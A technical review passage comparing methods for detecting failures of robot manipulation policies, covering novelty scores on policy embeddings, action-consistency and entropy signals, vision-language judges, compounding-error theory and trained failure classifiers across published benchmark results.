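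Adding the observation score to action entropy raised the average from 0.74 to 0.78, but almost all of the gain came from the two real tasks, which had 20 rollouts each. In simulation, with 1,500 rollouts, it improved Sorting by 0.01 and did not improve the other two tasks.

When FIPER required both observation novelty and action entropy to signal a failure, it had a TPR of 0.91 and a TNR of 0.65. When Römer and colleagues let either signal raise the alarm, the TPR was 1.00 and the TNR 0.05. Both alarms therefore stayed silent in 5% of successes, and at least one stayed silent throughout in no more than 65%, so the TNRs of the two separate alarms can add up to at most 0.70. Action entropy alone had a TNR of 0.56 with a similar window, which leaves roughly 0.14 for the novelty alarm. With these settings, the novelty alarm probably sounded in most successful rollouts, so requiring it as well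 could filter out few of the false alarms from action entropy.

This depends on the threshold. With a stricter threshold that stays constant over the rollout, the either-signal rule had a TPR of 0.93 and a TNR of 0.43, which might suit a robot whose failures could injure someone. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) also pairs a novelty score, the Mahalanobis distance on a VLA's features, with a second detector.

### What a time window can filter out

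Summing scores over a window reduces false alarms because a single odd frame then counts for less. If a successful rollout has 40 steps with independent, normally distributed scores, and each score has a 5% chance of exceeding the threshold, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or 87%. Suppose the detector instead sums the latest 20 scores at each step from step 20 onward, with the threshold set so that each sum has a 5% chance of exceeding it. Neighbouring sums share 19 of their 20 terms, so they mostly cross the threshold together or not at all, and the chance of a false alarm falls to about 20%.

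The window also makes a lasting change easier to see. If every score rises by the same amount, the sum rises by 20 times that amount, while the random variation grows only by a factor of about 4.5, the square root of 20. Real camera frames are not independent, so the benefit is smaller in practice. Waiting also has a physical rationale, as Römer and colleagues argue that policies can often cope with a brief unfamiliar moment, but several in a row are likely to lead to compounding error.

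In their tests, a monitor that used only the current step flagged most successful rollouts. Summing scores over a window of steps removed many of these false alarms and delayed detection only slightly. That comparison used thresholds set separately at each step, the kind most prone to false alarms. With a constant threshold, the observation score alone worked best with a window of one step, which means no summing.

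Summing novelty scores over a window makes false alarms from benign shift more likely. A new tablecloth, for example, stays on the table for the whole rollout and raises every score in the window.

### Familiar failures and novel successes

The best evidence for novelty scores in this study comes from the four groups of rollouts. Römer and colleagues found that failures from familiar starts scored higher, on average, than successes in novel scenes, and their observation score separated the two groups more clearly than PCA-kmeans or logpZO did. A score that responded only to the altered scene would have ranked the two groups in the opposite order. The failing robot apparently produced observations that were more unusual, as represented by the policy's own encoder, than those produced by deliberately changing the scene.

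This can be useful, as the stacking task shows. PCA-kmeans detected essentially every failure in that task, including the 80 or so in familiar scenes, with a TNR of 0.51. Only about 36% of the successes came from familiar scenes, so the monitor must have raised no alarm in at least about a quarter of the successes in altered scenes. It raised alarms after 19% of the time limit on average, so it wasn't just detecting that failed rollouts run longer.

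Averages can also hide a lot of overlap. Suppose every success in a novel scene scores 3, while 80% of failures in familiar scenes score 1 and the other 20% score 20. The failures have the higher average, 4.8, but four out of five of them score below every success. Römer and colleagues make a similar point about PCA-kmeans, whose average scores differed between successes and failures even though it raised many false alarms. The comparison also includes no familiar rollouts from the two real tasks, and only about 11 of the familiar failures come from Sorting.

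Agia and colleagues found the reverse order in another simulated task, in which two robots close a box. Their policy succeeded in 91% of familiar rollouts and 41% of rollouts with boxes of unfamiliar size or shape. They kept a running total of a distance computed on the policy's embedding, beginning at the start of each rollout, and set the threshold from successful familiar rollouts.

| Encoder | Familiar: TPR | Familiar: TNR | Altered: TPR | Altered: TNR |
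|---|---|---|---|---|
| The policy's own | 0.25 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| CLIP (pretrained) | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| ResNet (pretrained) | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

With the policy's own encoder, every success with an altered box scored above the threshold, but only a quarter of the failures in familiar scenes did. A random failure in a familiar scene therefore had at most a 25% chance of scoring higher than a random success with an altered box. In failures with an altered box, the alarm sounded after 1.6 seconds on average, so it was probably responding to the box. Yet when Agia and colleagues pooled both kinds of scene, the same monitor had a seemingly good TPR of 0.94 and TNR of 0.70.

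The two pretrained encoders, which had not been trained on the robot's demonstrations, detected all the failures in familiar rollouts. But they took about 16 and 18 seconds, so the length of the failed rollouts may have helped. There were also few such failures, since the policy failed in only 9% of familiar rollouts.

Detector performance can depend heavily on the task, as PushChair and PushT show. On PushChair, logpZO detected every failure with a true negative rate (TNR) of 0.83, while PCA-kmeans, using the same policy embeddings, raised an alarm immediately in all 20 rollouts. On PushT, logpZO detected only 17% of failures. It raised alarms in very few PushT rollouts and PCA-kmeans raised them in nearly all, but neither did much better than chance.

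The observation score did no better on PushT. It raised an alarm in 80% of failures and 69% of successes, typically within the first 2% of the time limit. Only about 42% of the successes came from altered scenes, so even if all of those set off the alarm, at least 46% of the familiar successes must have done so too. Römer and colleagues had set the threshold to allow alarms in at most 1% to 10% of familiar successes. Altered scenes can't explain this excess. A more likely cause is that they trained the score on the same 50 rollouts that they used to set the threshold. The network had learned to copy its target on those rollouts, which made their scores, and therefore the threshold, unusually low.

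Agia and colleagues, who collected the PushT rollouts, reported that embedding distance worked well on them. They summed the scores from the start of each rollout, while Römer and colleagues used windows. This could account for much of the disagreement, but the two studies also computed their distances differently.

### How much the altered scenes explain

Römer and colleagues say they changed the scenes to make the policy fail more often. This is practical, because it is hard to evaluate a failure detector on a test with few failures. But it also makes novelty correlate with failure by design. About 77% of the failures in the three simulated tasks come from altered scenes, so a monitor can score above chance by detecting the alteration, without using any information about how the attempt is going.

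Based on their rollout counts, a monitor that raised an alarm in every altered scene and no familiar one would have a balanced accuracy of 0.63 on Sorting, 0.59 on Stacking and 0.56 on PushT. No monitor that responds only to whether the scene was altered could do better.

On PushT, the three novelty scores ranged from 0.55 to 0.58, about what the alteration alone would give. On Sorting, logpZO reached 0.67 and the other two were below 0.63. On Stacking, all three were between 0.69 and 0.75, so they must have reflected something more than the alteration. This could be the progress of the attempt or the size of the change. If a slightly larger block is harmless and a much larger one is impossible to grasp, a score that grows with block size will predict failure without detecting any mistake by the robot.

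In the two real tasks, Römer and colleagues list every test rollout as altered. A detector that recognised only the alteration would therefore get a balanced accuracy of 0.50, the score PCA-kmeans got on PushChair. The 0.92 for logpZO is much better evidence, although the sample is small and the size of the change could again have contributed to the score. In Pretzel, a few failures came from twisting the rope around its own axis. This twist isn't visible in the first images and only shows once the robot has put down one end and the rope springs back.

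*Rewind-IL* (2026) links novelty and failure even more closely. An operator disturbs the robot in every rollout, for example by nudging objects or reopening a drawer, until part of the task visibly fails. This is a fair test of whether a monitor notices interference, but it provides much less evidence about failures without interference, such as a robot dropping a cup on its own.

### Failures in unaltered scenes

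The cleanest check uses rollouts in which nobody changed the scene. *DistAL* (O'Mahoney and Havoutis, 2026) ran π0.5 on ordinary LIBERO tasks, LIBERO-Plus and two real tasks with a pair of arms. It scored novelty as the average distance to the 10 nearest training observations, using features from the policy's image encoder. The table gives the AUROC for failure when the score is averaged over each rollout and when it is used on single frames, each labelled by its rollout's outcome.

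| | LIBERO, unaltered | LIBERO-Plus | Removing a pen lid | Unplugging a network cable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole rollouts | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.94 |
| Single frames | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.65 |

The score of 0.82 on unaltered LIBERO is good evidence that novelty can track failure even when nobody has induced the failures. But it probably rests on few failures, since π0.5 succeeded in about 95% of attempts at LIBERO's long tasks. It also measures detection after the fact, because the distance is averaged over the whole rollout, including whatever happens after the mistake. The distance tends to rise over time even during successful rollouts. Failed rollouts usually last longer, so they may have higher averages for that reason alone.

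The result also depends on where in the network the features come from. When O'Mahoney and Havoutis computed the same distance after the language model instead of before it, the AUROC on unaltered LIBERO fell to 0.31. At that layer, failed rollouts usually scored as more familiar than successful ones.

*Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* retested several of the same scores on LIBERO's ordinary long tasks, but also gave them embeddings from failed rollouts, so they were no longer pure novelty scores. Even with this help, logpZO had a balanced accuracy of 0.66 with OpenVLA and 0.79 with π0. On tasks held out from the monitor's data, these figures dropped to 0.55 and 0.68. Random network distillation dropped from 0.71 to 0.52 with π0. On the tasks in the monitor's data, action entropy did worse than logpZO with both policies, though it had done better on average in the FIPER tests. It had only 10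 samples per step here, compared with 30 to 256 in the FIPER tests.

O'Mahoney and Havoutis attribute the gap between their two real tasks to what the cameras can see. Failures with the network cable are obvious, because the cable stays plugged in or the arm misses the port. With the pen, the robot grips the lid correctly but slips as it pulls, which barely changes the image.

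## Case analyses: which failures leave a trace in the embedding

An overall TPR counts failures as different as the slipping pen lid and the missed network port equally, so a monitor with a good TPR can still miss nearly every failure of one kind. The table sorts failures by mechanism. No single experiment covers all seven kinds, so some entries were measured and others are inferred from how a density score works.

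| Failure | What the camera sees | When the embedding becomes unfamiliar | Can a novelty alarm come in time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input the policy cannot handle | Something new in the first image | At once | Yes, but it may also sound when the policy copes |
| Compounding error | An ordinary scene, then an arm or object slightly out of place | Some time after the first error | Sometimes, often with little warning |
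| Missed or slipping grasp | An empty gripper, or almost no change if the fingers hide the object | At the slip or later, if at all | Too late to prevent the slip, perhaps in time for another try |
| Wrong contact force | Often nothing until a part jams, bends or breaks | Late or never | Rarely |
| Endless retries or stalling | Familiar poses, repeated or held | Only if single images also look slightly wrong | Often, because the robot may do little harm while it retries |
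| Confident wrong goal or ignored instruction | A normal attempt at some other task | Possibly never | Only if the score takes the instruction into account |
| Steps in the wrong order | Normal steps, then perhaps an odd arrangement of objects | After the wrong step, if at all | Usually only after the wrong step |

### How small errors compound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the extra cost of imitating a demonstrator imperfectly can grow with the square of the task's length. Suppose a policy picks a wrong action with probability ε at each step of a T-step task, as long as it remains in states that the demonstrator visited. Its first error then comes at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1). In the worst case the robot never recovers and pays a cost of 1 for each of the T − t + 1 steps from then on. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of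 Imitation Learning* (2020) adds up these costs:

$$\text{extra cost} \;\lesssim\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}(T-t+1) \;\le\; \min(T,\ \varepsilon T^2)$$

With an error chance of 0.001 per step, 18% of 200-step rollouts contain at least one error (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.18). If the robot never recovers after an error, it loses an average of 18.8 steps per rollout, compared with the simpler upper bound of εT² = 40. Doubling the task to 400 steps raises the average loss to 70.5 steps, almost four times as much. If the robot recovered from every error within one step, it would lose an average of only 0.2 steps in the shorter task and 0.4 in the longer one.

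An "error" here is any action that differs from the demonstrator's. Many such actions do no harm, so the 18% is not a failure rate. But quadratic growth does occur in tasks where errors are hard to undo. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* proves that no algorithm can avoid it without further assumptions about the task.

A density score can respond to compounding error because a policy that has made a mistake may see observations quite unlike those in the demonstrations, as *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) points out. In this model, though, everything before the first error is familiar, so the score cannot predict that error. Among the 200-step rollouts with an error, the first error occurs at step 97 on average. If the embedding becomes unusual only 30 steps after the first error, about one in seven of these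 errors happens too late in the rollout to raise an alarm.

Robot actions are continuous, which makes the problem worse. A policy that chooses among a few buttons can match the demonstrator exactly, but one that outputs a velocity is nearly always slightly off. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that the error during execution can exceed the error on the demonstrator's states by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the task. This can happen even in a stable system, where the effects of a single disturbance die out quickly.

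The proof uses two physical systems, each with its own demonstrator. The demonstrations don't contain enough information to tell which system the policy is controlling. Each demonstrator's corrections stabilise one system but destabilise the other, so a policy that imitates closely enough to score well in training will destabilise one of them. Both systems are stable on their own, so doing nothing would be safe. In a simulation of such a system, sending no commands eventually led to smaller errors than any of the learned policies.

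The proof covers policies that are smooth and deterministic, or that add the same random noise in every state, but not the generative policies and action chunks common in robotics. In the simulation, a diffusion policy drifted less than a simple one, and less still when it executed actions in chunks. Simchowitz and colleagues also show that simple imitation works when the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the usual path. If the system is unstable, however, no method that learns only from recorded demonstrations can rule out exponential growth in error.

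When drift grows exponentially, a monitor has little time to warn of a failure. Suppose a gripper starts 0.1 mm off course, the deviation grows by 5% per step, the embedding looks unusual at 10 mm and the grasp becomes impossible at 20 mm. The alarm sounds at step 95, 14 steps before the grasp is lost at step 109. If the deviation grew by a constant amount per step and also reached 20 mm at step 109, the alarm would sound 54 steps before the loss. In both cases the drift starts in familiar states and ends in unfamiliar ones. This fits the results of Römer and colleagues, in which failures from familiar starts ended up with higher novelty scores, on average, than successes in altered scenes.

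### Erratic failures and confident ones

Agia and colleagues divide failures by how the policy acts. In an erratic failure, the policy keeps switching plans, for example between passing an obstacle on the left and passing it on the right until the robot hits it. In the other kind, the policy acts consistently but doesn't complete the task, for example because it stalls or puts an object in the wrong place. Their monitor, Sentinel, has a separate detector for each kind.

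The detector for erratic failures, STAC, compares successive plans. A policy that predicts 16 actions and executes 4 has 12 left over, which cover the same moments as the first 12 actions of its next plan. At each update, STAC samples many versions of the old plan (a and a′) and of the new one (b and b′), and measures how far apart the two groups are:

$$\hat D = \mathbb{E}[k(a,a')] + \mathbb{E}[k(b,b')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(a,b)], \qquad k(x,y)=e^{-\lVert x-y\rVert^2/\beta}$$

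The similarity k is 1 for identical plans and close to 0 for very different ones. If all the samples agree, the distance is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0. If the samples agree within each group but the new plan is very different from the previous one, the distance is close to 2. STAC adds up these distances over the rollout and raises an alarm when the total passes a conformal threshold.

To detect confident failures, Sentinel uses a vision-language model to check whether the robot is on course to finish, given the video so far, a description of the task and the time remaining. The table gives the TPR of each detector and of an alarm triggered by either one.

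| Test | STAC | Video model | Either | False alarm rate, either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing a box, mostly erratic failures | 99% | 77% | 100% | 13% |
| Covering an object, mostly confident failures | 12% | 85% | 88% | 11% |
| Pushing a real chair, 10 failures | 80% | 90% | 100% | 10% |

Agia and colleagues also produced confident failures in the box task. Across these and the object-covering failures combined, STAC detected 44% and Sentinel 93%. The video results come from 2024 models and varied greatly between them. GPT-4o judged the box task well but called nearly every successful covering a failure, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet did the reverse. GPT-4o flagged every rollout of the box task when given a single image instead of a video.

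The box task allows a direct comparison between STAC and an alarm based on distance in the policy's own embedding. In familiar scenes, STAC caught every failure, after 7 seconds on average, while the embedding alarm caught only a quarter of them and took 16 seconds when it sounded. In these few failures, the policy's plans therefore became inconsistent well before its embedding became unusual. With boxes of unfamiliar size, the embedding alarm sounded in every rollout, while STAC took 14.7 seconds to detect a failure but raised no alarm in 93% of successes.

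Agia and colleagues report no embedding scores for the confident failures. A cloth in the wrong place could make the final scene unfamiliar, but an arm that stalls in a common pose might not.

STAC can also miss slow drift. On the task of pushing a T-shaped block, it had a TPR of 95% when the policy executed eight actions between plans, 78% with four and 61% with two. The scene changes little over two steps, so the policy's successive plans stay similar even as the robot gradually goes off course.

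Agia acknowledges in the thesis that the two categories may not cover every failure and that Sentinel detects failures as they happen instead of predicting them. The categories also describe actions, so they don't determine what happens in the embedding. For example, a robot can act erratically while its views stay familiar, or confidently push an object to a place the object has never been.

### Retries, default actions and jerky movements

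*VLA-FAIL* compares a density score with an action score on the same failures. The density score is a Mahalanobis distance from the fine-tuning demonstrations, computed on features from just before the network outputs its actions. It therefore depends on the part of the policy that chooses what to do, unlike a score on the image encoder alone.

These features also depend on the random noise from which the policy generates its actions. *VLA-FAIL* therefore uses the same noise every time, so that only the observation can change the score. With π0.5, fixing the noise raised the average precision of another novelty score, random network distillation, from 0.49 to 0.73 across the real tasks. Average precision is a measure of detection accuracy.

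The action score measures how much consecutive action chunks differ in where they would move the gripper. It needs only one sampled chunk per update, whereas STAC needs dozens. It divides the difference between chunks by how far the gripper is moving, because a one-centimetre change of plan matters more during a slow, precise insertion than during a wide swing. It then averages over time, because a single change of plan may be reasonable.

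The action score works best when the robot moves rapidly and jerkily. The feature distance tends to detect more failures when the robot retries the same movement endlessly or falls back on "default" actions that don't fit the scene. The distance is measured one moment at a time, so it plausibly detects endless retrying because each retry happens with the object slightly out of place, in a situation that the demonstrations rarely contain. If every retry looked exactly like a normal first attempt, the distance would stay low however many there were.

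The next table gives scores averaged over the four LIBERO-Plus task sets for π0.5 and X-VLA, a smaller VLA with 0.9 billion parameters. Average precision is the precision of the alarms averaged over all levels of TPR, so higher is better. The delay score combines how late the alarms come with how many failures they miss, so lower is better. Both scores depend on how often the policy fails, so they can only be compared within the same policy.

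| Score | X-VLA: average precision | X-VLA: delay | π0.5: average precision | π0.5: delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature distance | 0.87 | 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| Action-chunk consistency | 0.96 | 0.27 | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| Either | 0.94 | 0.18 | 0.72 | 0.47 |
| STAC | 1.00 | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| Action entropy | 0.82 | 0.20 | 0.73 | 0.43 |

The action score detects failures more accurately than the feature distance with both policies. With X-VLA, the feature distance is faster than the action score, and combining the two is faster still. STAC ranks X-VLA's failures almost perfectly but does worst of the five with π0.5, so the trace a failure leaves in the actions also depends on the policy.

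*VLA-FAIL* also lists results for LIBERO-Plus at fixed alarm thresholds, but some of them can't be right. The feature distance alone is listed as catching every X-VLA failure, while the alarm that responds to either score is listed as catching 74% to 99%. The combined alarm can't catch fewer failures than one of its scores alone, so the column labels are probably mixed up.

The fixed-threshold results on real robots don't have this problem. The next table shows the TPR for six of the twelve combinations of task and policy. If an alarm required both scores to cross their thresholds, its TPR could be at most the sum of the two separate TPRs minus the TPR of an alarm that required only one score to cross.

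| Task and policy | Feature distance | Action consistency | Either | Both, at most | False alarm rate, either |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks, X-VLA | 7% | 47% | 52% | 2% | 0% |
| Drawer, X-VLA | 96% | 40% | 96% | 40% | 7% |
| Drawer, π0.5 | 61% | 50% | 69% | 42% | 33% |
| Kitchen, π0.5 | 1% | 89% | 89% | 1% | 12% |
| Stacking a T, π0.5 | 53% | 35% | 66% | 22% | 0% |
| Mixer, π0.5 | 24% | 17% | 33% | 8% | 0% |

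The lowest figures probably make the feature distance look weaker than it is. Each threshold comes from only 20 successful rollouts, so a single odd success can raise it above the scores of most failures. But the action score also does much better than the feature distance on Blocks and on Kitchen with π0.5 when they are compared without a threshold.

These results explain why *VLA-FAIL* raises an alarm on either signal. Many failures show up in only one of the two scores, and a monitor that required both would miss them. FIPER requires both because its novelty alarm alone sounded in so many successes. The choice depends on how reliable each alarm is. If two independent alarms each sound in 5% of successes and 60% of failures, the either-signal rule gives a false alarm rate of 9.75% and a TPR of 84%, while requiring both gives 0.25% and 36%. On the Drawer task with π0.5, the either-signal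 rule gave false alarms in a third of successes.

Neither score reliably detects failure in a policy whose features and actions are both consistent. *VLA-FAIL* gives two examples, a robot that confidently stops and one that ignores its instruction. On the Mixer task, which depends on a language instruction, the either-signal alarm missed two thirds of π0.5's failures. *VLA-FAIL* does not report how many of them involved an ignored instruction. Action entropy caught 77%, so the policy was undecided at some point in most of these failures.

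### Grasps and forces

A missed grasp can leave a trace in the embedding without changing the image much, if the policy also receives the gripper's opening. A gripper that holds a cup stops at the cup's width, while an empty one closes fully. A fully closed gripper is unusual during a lift, though not in itself. With a thin object such as a sheet of paper, the two openings are nearly the same. The signal comes after the miss, which is early enough to try again with a wooden block but too late if the miss has broken a wine glass.

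Force errors are harder to see. *On the Importance of Tactile Sensing for Imitation Learning* (2025) studied a robot that strikes matches, with four kinds of failure: touching the wrong place, making no contact, pressing too lightly, and pressing so hard that the match slides through the fingers. Adding touch sensors to a camera-based policy cut the failure rate by more than 40%, mainly by reducing contact and force errors. Policies with touch but no camera more often struck the wrong place. A stroke with too little force can look just like a good one until the stroke is over and the match hasn't lit.

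In *Gentle Object Retraction in Dense Clutter Using Multimodal Force Sensing* (2025), a robot had to pull objects out of a crowded space. A policy without force sensing failed to respond to large contact forces 412 times, compared with 22 times for a policy with it. In these moments the robot pushed hard but hardly moved, which on camera can look much like a pause.

*FILIC* (2025) gave every policy camera images and the position of the robot's hand, and gave some an estimate of the contact force as well. With the estimate, success rates on four real tasks rose by between 33 percentage points (inserting a plug) and 53 percentage points (a task with a cap).

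A closer camera helps, but touch helps more. In *Tactile Sensors Are an Effective Substitute for Wrist Cameras* (2026), the Toyota Research Institute compared the two on three contact tasks, using the same demonstrations and training settings. Adding wrist cameras to a policy that had only external views raised success by 18 to 28 points, while adding touch sensors instead raised it by 32 to 60 points. Success was higher with touch sensors than with wrist cameras on all three tasks, and the difference was significant on two.

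These experiments compare policies, not monitors, so they don't measure how many contact failures a density score would miss. A policy may also do better with touch because touch makes the relevant information easier to learn, even if a camera could have supplied it. *Imagining the Sense of Touch* (2026) gives some evidence of this. It trains a model to generate touch signals for a robot that has no touch sensors, then feeds them to a policy that expects touch input. On contact-sensitive tasks, one type of generated signal worked almost as well as real touch. A generated signal can't contain information that was missing from the model's inputs, so at least some of what the policy needed was available without touch sensors. A policy trained only on images may not have learned to represent that information, and then a score on its embedding can't use it.

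A monitor could instead read force sensors directly, but these have limits too. *VISTA* (2026) notes that a wrist force sensor can't measure how hard the fingers squeeze, because the forces of opposing fingers cancel inside the hand. It adds that camera-based touch sensors are fragile, and that vibration during free movement can disrupt a policy's training. *Learning When to See and When to Feel* (2026) deals with such noise by suppressing the force signal while the robot moves freely and using it during contact. A novelty score on force readings would probably need something similar to avoid false alarms whenever the arm moves quickly.

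### Wrong goals and wrong order

When a robot ignores its instruction, every image can come from an ordinary attempt at another task. Suppose the reference set contains 50 successful rollouts of fetching ketchup and 50 of fetching milk. If the robot is supposed to fetch milk but reaches for the ketchup, its images match the ketchup rollouts, so their distance to the reference set stays low. Comparing the images only with the milk rollouts would make the distance grow as soon as the arm turned toward the ketchup, possibly well before the grasp. This comparison requires successful rollouts for each instruction, and it fails if the arm follows the same path to both objects until the last moment.

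An embedding that combines the instruction with the image could in principle reveal the mismatch even with a mixed reference set. But a policy that has learned to ignore instructions, as several did in experiments by Fei and colleagues, is unlikely to keep that information in the features that produce its actions.

Confident stopping is difficult to detect for a related reason. Successful rollouts often end with the robot at rest, so the reference set may contain many observations of a motionless arm. The stalled robot in *VLA-Scope* likewise showed no visible sign of trouble at first. A score based on single observations can't distinguish an arm that has been still for one second from one that has been still for twenty, but a simple timer can.

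The order of steps is invisible to many density scores. If a monitor scores each observation separately and uses the highest score, shuffling the observations leaves the result unchanged:

$$\max_t\, s(z_t) = \max_t\, s(z_{\sigma(t)}) \quad \text{for any reordering } \sigma$$

The same is true of a sum over the whole rollout. A wrong step can still create an arrangement of objects that no successful rollout contains, but it may not. Suppose a robot is meant to open a drawer, put a cup inside and close the drawer, but closes it before picking up the cup. The drawer is now shut and the cup is on the table, as they were at the start. The embedding may then look most familiar just after the mistake. Sentinel's video model is more likely to detect the mistake, because it receives the images in order along with a description of the task. The method in *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning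 Via Statistical and Semantic Filtering*, which also uses a vision-language model, is still limited on tasks with a fixed order of steps.

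## Detectors trained on failures: what the embedding contains beyond density

A density score may miss a failure, such as a dropped cup, because the embedding lacks the relevant information or because the score doesn't use it. A classifier trained to predict outcomes from the same embedding can help show which is the case. If the classifier catches failures that the density score misses, the embedding contained the information.

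### One feature that matters and one that doesn't

Imagine an embedding with two features. The first, x, tracks the colour of the background, and the second, y, tracks how far the object has slipped out of the gripper. Among the reference successes, both average 0 with a standard deviation of 1 and vary independently. Among failures, y averages 3 and nothing else changes. The density score is the squared Mahalanobis distance, x² + y². The likelihood ratio, which gives the best alarm, has the logarithm

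$$\log\frac{f(x,y)}{s(x,y)} = \frac{y^2-(y-3)^2}{2} = 3y-4.5$$

The background drops out because it has the same distribution in successes and failures.

| Rollout | x | y | Density score | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary success | 0 | 0 | 0 | −4.5 |
| Success in front of a new wall | 4 | 0 | 16 | −4.5 |
| Dropped object, usual wall | 0 | 3 | 9 | 4.5 |

Any threshold low enough to catch the dropped object also flags the success in front of the new wall. The density score weights each feature only by how much it varies among the reference successes. A classifier trained on outcomes can instead learn to give x no weight.

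An engineer could also fix the density score by adding successes with many backgrounds to the reference set. If that raised the standard deviation of x to 4, the new wall would score 1 and the dropped object would still score 9. But this only works for harmless changes that someone thought to include. If every failure in the classifier's training data happened in front of a red wall, the data can't show whether the wall or the slipping matters, and the classifier will probably use both.

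Real embeddings don't come with labelled features, but *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) extracted some using a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an embedding as a long list of numbers, most of them zero. The method kept the numbers that reliably matched a concept from a fixed list, which included "bowl grasped" and "gripper closing next". With π0.5, a linear alarm trained on these features from successes and failures had an AUROC of 0.991, compared with 0.988 for the full set of internal features, and raised half as many false alarms. In training, a rollout counted as failing only once the robot had dropped the object or fallen behind successful attempts, so the high score may mostly reflect failures already under way.

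An embedding can contain information that the policy doesn't act on. In *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) told a fine-tuned π0.5 to fetch a different fruit from the one in its original task, but it reached for the original fruit in all ten attempts. They then trained a linear model on the policy's internal features to estimate how much of the task remained. The first version gave nearly the same estimate whether or not the instruction matched the demonstration. A second version, which used a later layer and had mismatched instructions in its training data, estimated almost no progress when the instruction named the wrong object. The mismatch was therefore detectable, at least on recorded demonstrations, although the second version tracked ordinary progress much less accurately.

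### New tasks as benign novelty

*SAFE* tests whether a detector trained on failures works on tasks absent from its training data. In the LIBERO experiments, the researchers withheld three of the ten long tasks from the detector, so every rollout of those three tasks was new to it. Many of these rollouts still succeeded. The policies had been fine-tuned on LIBERO and succeeded in 54% to 85% of attempts across the ten tasks. A score that depended only on whether the task was new would be the same for all rollouts of the withheld tasks, so its AUROC on them would be 0.5.

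*SAFE* begins its analysis with t-SNE plots of the policies' features. With π0-FAST, failing rollouts from different tasks fell in the same region, which *SAFE* calls a "failure zone". This policy usually failed by making unstable movements that carried the arm into odd positions outside the camera's view, and a density score might well flag those positions too. OpenVLA tended to freeze or shake in place, and its failures formed many small clusters. On a real arm, where the 13 tasks were more varied, the plot showed no clear separation between successes and failures.

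The detector is a small network g that scores the embedding e at each step. It squashes each score to between 0 and 1 with the function σ and adds them up:

$$s_t = \sum_{\tau=1}^{t} \sigma(g(e_\tau))$$

Training pushes the sum up in failed rollouts and down in successful ones. A second version uses a recurrent network, which carries memory from step to step. Both versions need only the final outcome of each rollout, but they also treat the ordinary steps before a mistake as failing.

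For comparison, the researchers computed both distances and learned novelty scores on the same features. The table gives the AUROC for detecting failure. The simulation columns average the results of three experiments in LIBERO and one in SimplerEnv, a simulator built to match real robot data.

| Score | Simulation, seen tasks | Simulation, unseen tasks | Real arm, seen tasks | Real arm, unseen tasks |
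|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.54 |
| Nearest neighbours (Euclidean) | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Nearest neighbours (cosine) | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| PCA-kmeans | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Random network distillation | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| logpZO | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| Trained, recurrent | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.59 |
| Trained, per step | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.64 |

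On seen tasks in simulation, the best distances did as well as the trained networks. On unseen tasks, the Mahalanobis distance lost 13 points and the per-step network lost 3.

None of the rows is a pure density score, because each baseline subtracts a score for failures from a score for successes. In the two-feature example, subtracting squared distances gives

$$[x^2+y^2]-[x^2+(y-3)^2] = 6y-9$$

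This is twice the log ratio, in which the background cancels. The baselines therefore had the same labels as the trained networks and some of the same protection against flagging harmless novelty as failure. A pure density score lacks this protection, so it could do worse on new tasks than the baselines in the table.

Most of the trained network's advantage comes from SimplerEnv. On unseen tasks there, the per-step network had an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.71 for cosine distance. In the three LIBERO experiments, the network ranged from 4 points better than cosine distance to 4 points worse. SimplerEnv rollouts continue until the time limit even after the robot succeeds, so the network may partly be detecting finished tasks. The LIBERO experiments avoided a similar problem by scoring each rollout only up to the length of the shortest rollout of the same task.

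The least encouraging result came from the real arm, where the per-step network dropped from 0.87 to 0.64 on unseen tasks, more than either nearest-neighbour distance did. Much of what the network had learned about failure apparently applied only to its training tasks. The embedding may still contain a more general sign of failure, but none of the detectors found a strong one.

Some early alarms may also come from recognising a difficult task. With π0-FAST in LIBERO, the per-step network caught 40% of failures after the first time step, before the robot could have made a visible mistake. Alarms that early probably reflect the task or the starting scene, though they can still be useful.

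New tasks also affected the false alarm rate. With conformal thresholds set on successes from seen tasks, the false alarm rate on unseen tasks stayed close to the chosen level in two of the five experiments and exceeded it in the other three. No baseline kept to the chosen level in all five experiments either.

*Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* tested the same per-step network on VLABench, another simulated benchmark, and on two groups of real tasks. The policy was π0.5, and the distances again used embeddings from failures. The table gives balanced accuracy for seen tasks before the slash and for unseen tasks after it.

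| Score | VLABench | Real cube tasks | Real kitchen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.64 / 0.61 | 0.68 / 0.68 | 0.78 / 0.63 |
| Nearest neighbours (cosine) | 0.54 / 0.70 | 0.67 / 0.66 | 0.69 / 0.64 |
| logpZO | 0.62 / 0.67 | 0.70 / 0.66 | 0.90 / 0.84 |
| Trained, per step | 0.79 / 0.64 | 0.99 / 0.80 | 0.78 / 0.88 |
| Trained to find the worst moment | 0.86 / 0.71 | 0.97 / 0.91 | 0.97 / 0.97 |

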